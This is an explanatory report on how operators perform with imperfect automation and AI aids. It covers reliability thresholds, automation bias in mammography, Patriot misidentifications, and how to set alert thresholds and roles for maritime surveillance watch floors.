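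Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies with 35 comparisons between people working with imperfect automation and people working without it. They included a study only if participants could see all the raw data and knew, from training or instructions, that the automation made errors. They scored each comparison 1 if the automation significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels received 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

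These scores depend heavily on how many people took part, since a large effect in a small study may not be statistically significant. Rein and colleagues therefore measured the size of each effect as the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They dropped seven of the 16 studies, mostly because these lacked a suitable baseline or did not compare it with a specific level of reliability, and added three others. This gave 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and the line crossed zero at 65 percent reliability. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

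The individual results suggest that factors other than reliability matter a great deal. At a reliability of 67 percent, automation improved performance on an artificial visual search task by about three standard deviations, but an aid for certified air traffic controllers with the same reliability had almost no effect (0.07). At 80 percent, both comparisons from a study of drone operation were slightly negative. There is also little evidence that a threshold exists. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, in which participants had several tasks and the measured task was not the main one. Rein and colleagues point out that they could not have calculated a crossover without these two studies.

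The formula for joint accuracy explains why no single threshold could fit every task. If u is the operator's accuracy alone, and a is greater than (1 − b) × h, advice helps the operator only when:

r > (u − (1 − b) × h) / (a − (1 − b) × h)

For the operator in the first example, the break-even reliability is 80 percent. It falls to 62 percent if the operator catches 80 percent of the software's errors instead of 50 percent. It also depends on the operator's skill. Suppose h always equals the operator's accuracy alone, and a and b stay at 90 and 50 percent. An operator who is right 70 percent of the time alone then benefits from software that is right more than 64 percent of the time. For an operator who is right 90 percent of the time alone, the break-even reliability is 100 percent. Even perfect software wouldn't help this operator, who would reject one in ten of its correct answers.

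Whether a system meets the threshold also depends on which cases its reliability figure covers. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply their result to Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. When they counted many aircraft pairs that had correctly triggered no warning, the program's reliability was above the confidence interval for the threshold. When they counted none of these pairs, it was below the interval. Predictive value does not depend on these pairs, but the researchers found no statistically reliable relationship between it and the benefit of automation.

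### How far operators fall short of ideal use

A person who combined two sources of evidence perfectly would not need a 70 percent threshold, because even weak evidence would help. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how far people fall short of this ideal. In three experiments, 113 adults recruited at an Australian university judged whether images of random blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up about 52 percent of each image. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was right 93 percent of the time. After every image they learned whether their answer was correct.

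Bartlett and McCarley measured performance by sensitivity, written d′, which describes how well someone separates two kinds of case regardless of which answer they favour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the aid had a d′ of 3. If operator and aid make their errors independently, the best possible combination weights each one's evidence by its sensitivity and achieves:

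ideal d′ = √(d′ of operator² + d′ of aid²)

Without the aid, the participants' d′ was about 2, so ideal use of the aid would have given a d′ of about 3.6, or roughly 96 percent correct. In the first experiment, the aid raised their hit rate from 82 to 90 percent and lowered their false-alarm rate from 14 to 10 percent. If both colours were equally common, their accuracy rose from 84 to 90 percent. As in the example of the AIS gaps, they did better than they had alone but worse than the aid, which was 93 percent accurate.

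Across the three experiments, the aid increased d′ by an average of 0.54. Bartlett and McCarley compared the aided result with seven ways of combining the operator's judgement with the aid's.

| Way of combining the judgements | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight the evidence of operator and aid by their sensitivity (ideal use) | 1.00 |
| Give both kinds of evidence equal weight | 0.92 |
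| Ideally adjust how much evidence an answer needs after seeing the aid's answer | 0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if operator and aid both judge the image blue | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93 percent of the time | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | −0.27 |

Participants would have done better by copying the aid every time, and only the coin toss was clearly worse than their own performance. Following the aid in 93 percent of disagreements came closest to their overall sensitivity, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use this rule to predict roughly how well an aided operator will perform. But the rule does not describe how participants decided, because they favoured the aid's answer much less strongly than it implies.

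Participants may have shifted towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. This explanation fits the data about as well as a model in which each participant deferred to the aid at their own fixed rate, anywhere from never to always. In both models, many people made too little use of a good aid's advice.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence, but participants who saw this number gained no more from the aid than those who saw only a colour. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

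Students who judge coloured dots for 45 minutes may not behave like watch officers, and the experiments used only one level of reliability. The aid's errors in the experiments were also unrelated to what the participant saw in the image. The ideal is harder to reach at sea, because an operator and a program that both rely on AIS may make the same error, which leaves less to gain from combining them. People may find it easier to combine their judgements with another person's than with an aid's. According to the conference abstract *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, pairs of people working on a similar task were substantially more efficient than people working with an automated aid.

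According to the formula for ideal use, an aid below the 70 percent threshold can still help. An aid with a d′ of 1 is right about 69 percent of the time, but ideal use of its evidence would raise the accuracy of an operator with a d′ of 2 from 84 to about 87 percent. If such an aid makes people perform worse, the cause is how they use it or the attention it takes from other work, since the advice contains useful information.

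### Combinations compared with the better of the two

In other tasks too, a person and a machine together do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and both together. The effects are in Hedges' g, which, like the measure in the FAA note, expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations.

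On average, the combinations of person and AI beat the person alone by 0.64 (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether a combination beat the better of the two depended mainly on which one that was. When it was the person, the combination did better by 0.46, but when it was the AI, the combination did worse by 0.54.

For example, in one of the experiments, an AI that recognised fake hotel reviews was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and both together 69 percent. In a bird identification task, a different AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and both together 90 percent. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 percent, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred images, and more if they also rejected any correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues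 suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI, which in the formula would mean a lower b for a given a. The analysis does not test this explanation directly.

These averages may not apply to a watch floor. About 85 percent of the effects came from tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. Results also varied far more than chance would explain. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, and surveillance of a whole sea is such a task. The comparison is also slightly too strict on the combination of person and AI, because it uses the better of their two separate scores, which luck tends to inflate.

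Another objection is that many of the experiments measured overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a person may still be needed to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They recommend measures that account for how likely each kind of error is and how serious its consequences would be. Where law or safety rules out letting the AI decide alone, they consider it appropriate to compare the person using AI with the person alone.

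The pattern persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Without outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. Only 171 of the effects, about 9 percent, included a measurement of the AI alone, so the comparison with the better of the two rests on a small part of the literature.

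AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some errors may remain. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but was associated with a larger gain over the person alone in the 2026 analysis. Gains were also larger where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that neither link shows cause and effect, because experiments with explanations or a division of labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

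Skilled people can beat both baselines when they know things that the AI does not. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI systems in 24 matches. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems and gave a final answer. The combination did better than the people or the AI alone, and in 5.5 percent of cases a team found a right answer that neither the players nor the AI had at first.

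The players still misjudged some of the advice, missing 3.9 percent of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and wrongly giving way to the AI in 1.7 percent of cases. When one AI system repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. The setting also favoured cooperation, because the question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and AI had different strengths. The result therefore supports pairing an operator with software that has different weaknesses, but does not predict how often such pairs occur in practice.

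### A test with three arms

A watch floor can find out whether the advice helps by testing the operator alone, the automation alone and both together. All three tests need cases of the same difficulty, with known answers and in realistic proportions. There must also be few enough cases for one person to work through in a watch.

In the operator-alone arm, operators receive the same charts, images and time as in the combined arm, but no advice. If the software also merges the sensor data, operators working alone should still see the merged picture. Otherwise the test will measure the combined effect of the advice and the merged data. Each operator can work in both arms, with half starting alone and half with the advice, but should not see the same case twice.

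The automation-alone arm needs no additional participants. The evaluator takes the advice that the software gave in the combined arm and scores it as if it were the final decision. Without this arm, the evaluator cannot tell whether the operators did better or worse than the software would have done alone.

In the combined arm, the evaluator records whether each piece of advice was correct, whether the operator accepted it and whether the final answer was right. These records give r, a, b and h. If the joint accuracy is disappointing, they show whether the operators rejected too much correct advice, accepted too much wrong advice or could not find the right answer after rejecting it.

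Operators can also write down an answer before the advice appears, as the quiz teams did. This shows which answers the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The operator-alone arm is still needed, because operators who know that advice is coming may make less effort with their first answer. Committing to an answer may also make them less willing to change it. If operators will normally see the advice from the start, the main comparison should also show it from the start.

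Participants should be the people who will do the job. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 tested novices, who may differ considerably from experienced watch officers in how accurate they are without advice and how well they spot wrong advice.

The test also has to be large enough. With 90 percent reliability, 200 cases contain only about 20 pieces of wrong advice. If operators accept 10 of these, the true value of b could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Adding wrong advice would make the estimate more precise, but operators would then experience less reliable software than they will have in service and might accept less of its advice. An evaluator needs nearly 700 independent cases in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a joint accuracy of 85 percent from one of 90 percent. Several operators have to share these cases, since one person's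 results may reflect that person's habits.

Before the test begins, the watch floor should decide how many wasted patrols do as much harm as one missed smuggler, and which delays it can accept. It can then compare the harm in the three arms (operator alone, automation alone and the two combined). If the combination does less harm than either one alone, there is a good case for using it. If the operator alone does best, the watch floor should not show operators the advice until the software or the way they use it improves. If the automation alone does best but may not act without a person's approval, the watch floor can still use the combination, provided that it does less harm than the operator alone. The difference between the combination and the automation alone then shows how much harm the operators' decisions add.

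## Choosing whether the operator supervises, verifies or carries out the advice

Results from testing operators and automation together apply only to the role the operators had in the test. The same officers may do well when they open every vessel's track before acting, but badly when they watch a screen and step in only if something looks wrong. The people running a watch floor therefore have to choose a role for each kind of alert, based mainly on how soon harm would occur and whether the operator can get evidence that the software did not use.

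| Role | What the operator must know about reliability | Time and evidence needed | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervising** | How often the automation fails without any warning, and in which conditions | Time to notice the error, understand the situation and take over, plus a source of information besides the automation's own display | Late or never, because the operator overlooks an error that triggers no alert |
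| **Verifying** | The predictive value of this kind of alert, and which cases the software tends to get wrong | Some minutes for each alert, and evidence the software did not use | The operator approves wrong advice without really checking it |
| **Carrying out** | The predictive value in present conditions, before the watch begins | No time for a check during the event, so the evidence has to come from earlier tests | At once, in the consequences of the action |

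### Supervising automation of different reliability

A supervisor should watch less reliable automation more closely, but people do not always do so. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a technical report in the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's 2026 series, describes an experiment in which 17 Army aviators did four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for each task, either on their own initiative or when prompted because their performance had dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two five-minute trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

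Ranes and colleagues define reliance as how long the aviators kept the automation on. An aviator could leave it on and still check everything it did, so this is not reliance in the narrow sense. The aviators kept it on for similar lengths of time at both levels of reliability, and their stated trust in it did not predict how long they used it. The type of task mattered more. The aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for resource management, 51 for tracking, 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

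With 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability. The less reliable automation also differed in its response times and performance limits, which are harder to notice than a plainly wrong answer. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. Scores were higher when the automation was on for longer, but the aviators did not rate their workload any lower, perhaps because they kept monitoring the automation.

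Even when errors are obvious, a supervisor needs to see many cases to judge how reliable the automation is. Suppose a supervisor sees the outcomes of ten cases and concludes that the automation is 70 percent reliable if its advice was wrong in two or more, and 90 percent reliable otherwise. The supervisor will be wrong about 26 percent of the time if the true figure is 90 percent, and about 15 percent of the time if it is 70 percent. Supervisors therefore need the record of earlier watches as well as their impression of the current one.

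### Supervising several ships

People who supervise autonomous ships from remote operation centres on shore face the same problem with less time to respond. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers. Each participant supervised either one or three simulated vessels and had either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. The automation detected the problem and handed over control in one event, but the participant had to detect it in the other.

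Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without a decision-support system. Navigators did no better overall than gamers. Monitoring passively for half an hour rather than five minutes affected participants' boredom but made little difference to their performance. A real watch lasts much longer, so boredom could have a larger effect there than in the experiment.

Twenty seconds is probably too little time for an operator to take over in practice. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. It also cites a survey on merchant ships that suggests people may need minutes to reach the controls, understand the situation and respond.

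Plans for shore centres sometimes assume that one person can look after more ships than in these experiments. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a "six-ships concept" for open sea with little traffic. An operator would spend about 10 minutes on each ship, inspecting all six every hour. If a silent error began just after an inspection, the operator would not look at that ship again for 50 minutes, and at 12 knots the ship would travel 10 nautical miles in that time. Zhang and colleagues doubt that current displays support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed ship.

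Experience may help operators manage their attention. *Multi-vessel Monitoring* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in which an experienced captain monitored replays of four vessels' voyages. His gaze depended on how congested the waters were, and his mental workload stayed stable. Murai concludes that operators need experience of both the ship and the area. Because the voyages were recorded, the experiment did not test whether the captain could have taken control of one ship while the other three kept sailing.

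The IMO adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026 that combines several roles in one job. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), crew on board and ashore should be able to supervise the system, verify its decisions and override it if necessary. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. An operator with six ships may be able to supervise, verify and override the system on only one of them at a time.

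### The time a real check takes

Verification reduces the risk of overlooking a problem because the alert shows the operator where to look, but the operator still needs time to look. In *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025), four Swedish shore operators tried a simulated system for watching stretches of coast that no vessel traffic service (VTS) covers. Each alert came with a suggested solution. In one scenario, a ship ran aground within two minutes of the start.

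The operators wanted 10 to 15 minutes instead, because after a ship is warned, someone must make sure that the crew has received the warning and is acting on it. They also wanted to know what the suggestion was based on, and to replay the traffic from before the alert. A VTS operator who checks an alert far down the coast may have to stop watching the area they are responsible for, which is a difficulty unrelated to the display.

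The number of alerts limits how long the operator can spend on each. If the 109 alerts in the earlier worked example came in a single eight-hour watch, the operator would have less than four and a half minutes for each, even without a break. An operator who needs ten minutes for a proper check could examine at most 48. The operator would only glance at the other 61, but the log might still record them as verified.

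### Radiologists with wrong advice

Radiologists reading mammograms can check advice against the image itself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this by asking 27 of them to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

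| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists classified about 62 percent of them correctly and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. The suggestions were 70 percent reliable, so copying every one would have given 70 percent, and most of the checking therefore did not improve joint accuracy.

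The radiologists read every mammogram with advice, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misclassified without it. The run of ten correct suggestions may also have made them less careful. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), only five of the radiologists were in the very experienced group.

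A newer experiment, published in July 2026 by Taib, Partridge and colleagues as *Automation bias in action*, included the missing comparison. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read mammograms without AI, then used a commercial AI product six weeks later. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity (hit rate) for these cancers fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it.

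False marks did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the AI had marked, up from 21 percent. They seem to have been able to dismiss a wrong mark, but to have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. In the terms used for alarms, the problem was more one of reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) than of compliance (acting on an alarm).

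Eye movements explain only part of the 32-percentage-point drop in sensitivity. On the cancers without a mark, readers made only slightly fewer fixations per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). They may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

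AI improved breast cancer screening in the largest completed test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

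Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups. Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI group did not do worse by more than the margin set in advance. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

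The trial and the laboratory experiments are compatible because they measured different things. The experiments used a high proportion of wrong advice to measure how often radiologists accept it. MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI in ordinary screening, where the AI's help with cancers that radiologists would have missed can outweigh the harm from its errors. The trial also tested a way of dividing the work, in which a second reader checked only the examinations that most needed it. A watch floor could similarly require a second officer only for alerts that might lead to a boarding.

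It is not yet known whether the Swedish result holds elsewhere. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that is planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Deciding before seeing the advice

As a safeguard, operators on a real watch could also write down their own answer before the advice appears, as participants do in many experiments. This makes them examine the evidence first, but they can still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

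AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues with six breast radiologists and 200 examinations. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, so that the errors were plausible. Radiologists who saw the AI's recommendation first followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they gave their own assessment first, they revised it towards the altered advice in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent). The sample is too small to rule out a difference of around 10 percentage points in either direction, but the results do not suggest that deciding first is enough to prevent misuse.

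The order is more useful if a disagreement leads to a further check. Suppose an operator is right in 80 percent of yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases:

- Both are right in 72.
- Only the software is right in 18.
- Only the operator is right in 8.
- Both are wrong in 2.

The operator and the software disagree in 26 of the 100 cases. If the operator settles only these with new evidence, such as a radio call or a satellite image, 98 of the final answers will be right.

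The gain is smaller if the operator's and the system's errors are not independent. If a false AIS signal leads both to the same wrong answer in 6 of 100 cases instead of 2, resolving every disagreement gives at most 94 right answers.

On a watch floor, an officer who sees an alert already knows that the software has flagged the vessel. The officer's judgement would be independent only if the display mixed flagged and unflagged tracks and hid which were which until the officer had answered. This would also uncover some suspicious vessels that the software had missed. But it takes extra time, so it suits slow, serious cases better than urgent ones.

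### Carrying out advice within a minute

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had very little time to check its advice. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), says the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado's descent met them.

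The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could check whether the aircraft answered an identification signal. It did not, probably because its equipment had failed. But the system already used the lack of an answer as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the check gave the crew no independent evidence. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.

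The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Their formal role was to verify the classification before firing, but they lacked the time and evidence to do more than carry out the advice.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to US Central Command's investigation, the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

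The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot missile system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The Board found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq made only nine ballistic-missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

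The board recommended involving operators more, but that would help only if they also had more time or better evidence. Otherwise the main protection has to be in place before the event, through narrower criteria for what counts as a target and a rule on when to hold fire.

### Roles for three vessel alerts

Few decisions at sea are as urgent or as final as firing a missile, so a watch floor can often begin with an action that does little harm if the alert is wrong. Let p be the predictive value of an alert, W the harm of acting on a false one, L the extra harm that a real case does while the operator checks, and K the cost of the check. If the check always reveals the truth, acting at once is better when:

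(1 − p) × W < p × L + K

The table applies this reasoning to three alerts, with invented but plausible figures.

| Alert | Predictive value | Time before serious harm | Evidence besides AIS | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship may be dragging its anchor towards a cable | 5% | 15 minutes | The crew's answer by radio | Carry out a radio warning, then verify |
| A fishing vessel enters a closed zone | 90% for the entry, unknown for fishing | Several hours | Satellite image or patrol | Supervise |
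| A ship may be using a false identity | 30% | Usually hours or days | Satellite image, port records | Verify |

Suppose the ship in the anchor alert is 2 nautical miles from the cable and moving at 8 knots. It will reach the cable in 15 minutes, probably before a patrol aircraft or a new satellite image could help. With a predictive value of 5 percent, the officer will make 19 needless radio calls for each real case. That is acceptable if the chance to save a cable is worth more than 19 calls. The software might also send the first message itself. One operator in the study by Praetorius and colleagues thought this could help at four in the morning, by giving a tired operator time to prepare their own call.

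The radio call is also a check, because a crew whose anchor is down by accident has good reason to look, but a crew that is damaging the cable on purpose may lie or stay silent. Before sending a patrol boat, which costs far more than a call, the officer should compare the ship's speed with its earlier speed in the same weather, or ask the crew of a nearby vessel what they can see.

Entries to a fishing zone are too frequent for an officer to check each one. At 5 minutes per check, 200 entries a day would take almost 17 hours. The software can reliably compare a reported position with a boundary, and a vessel that is only passing through does no harm, so the software can log the entries and follow the tracks while an officer supervises. The danger is that the software may miss entries without anyone noticing. For example, if the authorities move the boundary and nobody updates the software,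 it will raise no alerts in the new part of the zone. The officer should therefore examine a few unflagged tracks near the boundary on every watch. An inspector should also verify that a vessel was fishing before anyone imposes a fine.

An alert that a ship is using a false identity calls for verification, because the ship's own signal cannot confirm who it is and a mistaken boarding does real harm. All three such alerts in the Swedish Coastguard's trial were wrong. The officer usually has time to look at an optical satellite image and write down the ship's type and approximate length before seeing the identity it claims. If the two conflict, the officer can ask the port whether the ship of that name is at its berth. But if the ship slows down near a cable during these checks, the officer should make the radio call first and finish checking its identity afterwards.

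## Setting what triggers an alert and how often

Whether an operator has time to verify alerts depends largely on how many the software raises. Surveillance software typically gives each vessel track a score for how suspicious it looks and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The scores of harmless and suspicious vessels overlap, so a fishing boat circling over a shoal may score higher than a smuggler that keeps to a shipping lane. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more smugglers but raises more false alarms. Reducing both missed smugglers and false alarms takes better evidence, such as radar positions to compare with AIS.

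### Two thresholds for the same traffic

Suppose the 10,000 tracks of the earlier worked example, 10 of them suspicious, all fall within one eight-hour watch. At the lower threshold, the software has the hit rate of 90 percent and the false-alarm rate of 1 percent used there. A higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent. If the scores of harmless and suspicious tracks follow normal curves with the same spread, the hit rate then falls to about 70 percent. The sensitivity d′ is the same at both thresholds:

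z(0.90) − z(0.01) = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61

z(0.70) − z(0.001) = 0.52 + 3.09 = 3.61

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per watch | 109 | 17 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 |
| Predictive value | 8% | 41% |
| Suspicious vessels that trigger no alert | 1 | 3 |
| Time to check every alert, at 10 minutes each | 1,090 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Suspicious vessels missed if one operator does all the checking | 6 | 3 |

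The last row differs from the fifth because, as calculated earlier, one operator can check only 48 of the 109 alerts in a watch. If the operator checks them in the order they arrive, those 48 will include about 4 of the 9 correct ones. The watch floor as a whole therefore misses more smugglers at the lower threshold, even though the software misses fewer. With three operators to check alerts, the lower threshold would be better.

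At an intermediate threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the software would raise about 48 alerts and find 8 of the 10 suspicious vessels. Handling those alerts would take up one operator's entire watch, leaving no time for other work or a break.

The predictive value is an average over all alerts, and the weakest ones are much less likely to be correct. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one adds 92 alerts, only 2 of them correct, so finding each additional smuggler takes 46 checks, or 460 minutes. At the lower threshold, about 1 in 12 alerts is correct overall, compared with about 1 in 150 for tracks that only just trigger an alert.

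The weakest alerts are therefore the ones to consider when choosing a threshold. Let p be the probability that a track with a given score is suspicious, D the harm that a check prevents if it is, and K the cost of the check. If operators have time for the check, an alert is worth raising when:

p × D > K

If catching a smuggler is worth 50 checks, the software should alert the operator to any track with more than a 2 percent probability of being a smuggler's. Because that probability depends on the base rate of smuggling, one threshold will rarely suit both a quiet coast and a smuggling route.

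An aid's overall reliability does not show where its alert threshold is set. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with a mine-detection aid that was right in 83 of every 100 trials at both of its settings. Half of the trials contained a mine. Per 100 trials, the aid gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses at the first setting, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses at the second. By these figures, at the first setting the aid was right 87 percent of the time when it gave an alert and 80 percent when it stayed silent. At the second, it was right 79 percent of the time when it gave an alert and 88 percent when it stayed silent. An operator who knew only the 83 percent figure could not tell whether to be more careful when the aid gave an alert or when it stayed silent.

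### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

In the early 2000s, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with alerts from reliance on silence. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, so operators respond late or ignore alerts (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses reduce reliance, so operators spend more time on their own checks and less on other work. If the two effects were completely separate, an operator whose software often raised false alarms but never missed anything would doubt its alerts but still trust its silence.

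Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this prediction with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that they developed into a journal article the following year. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 80 test trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid that spoke an alert, and two had aids that were right in 60 percent of trials. One imperfect aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right.

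| Aid | Students agreed with correct alerts | With false alarms | With correct silence | With misses | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% | 2.61 |

Students without an aid had a d′ of 3.03. Students with the aid prone to false alarms did significantly worse than this, while the aid prone to misses made no statistically clear difference. Both aids were equally reliable, but based on the rates of agreement, students were right in about 82 percent of trials with the aid prone to false alarms and 89 percent with the aid prone to misses.

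Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every alert, but they checked the gauge when the aid gave no alert and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. However, they also reported a failure in 18 percent of the trials in which the aid was correctly silent.

Students whose aid gave false alarms rejected about two thirds of them. In trials with no failure and no alert, these students also had significantly larger tracking errors than students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, because the students were looking at the gauge even though this aid never missed a failure.

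The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students using it may therefore have looked at the gauge early because they expected to have to read it soon, rather than because they distrusted the silence. Their answers fit this explanation, since they agreed with correct silence as often as students with the perfect aid did. But each student experienced only eight such silences, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

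Eye movements are consistent with the tracking errors. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared a low threshold that produced false alarms with a high one that produced misses, again at 60 percent reliability. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges behind the alerts and away from their other tasks, although the experiment was too small for firm conclusions about performance. Meyer's distinction can still be useful, because compliance and reliance can be different behaviours even if false alarms reduce both.

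A threshold's effect on compliance can change which threshold is better. In the worked example, checking every alert at the higher threshold finds 7 suspicious vessels. Even with enough staff, the lower threshold finds more only if operators properly check at least 78 percent of its alerts. If they skip a quarter of them because the predictive value is 8 percent, they find fewer suspicious vessels than at the higher threshold and do far more work.

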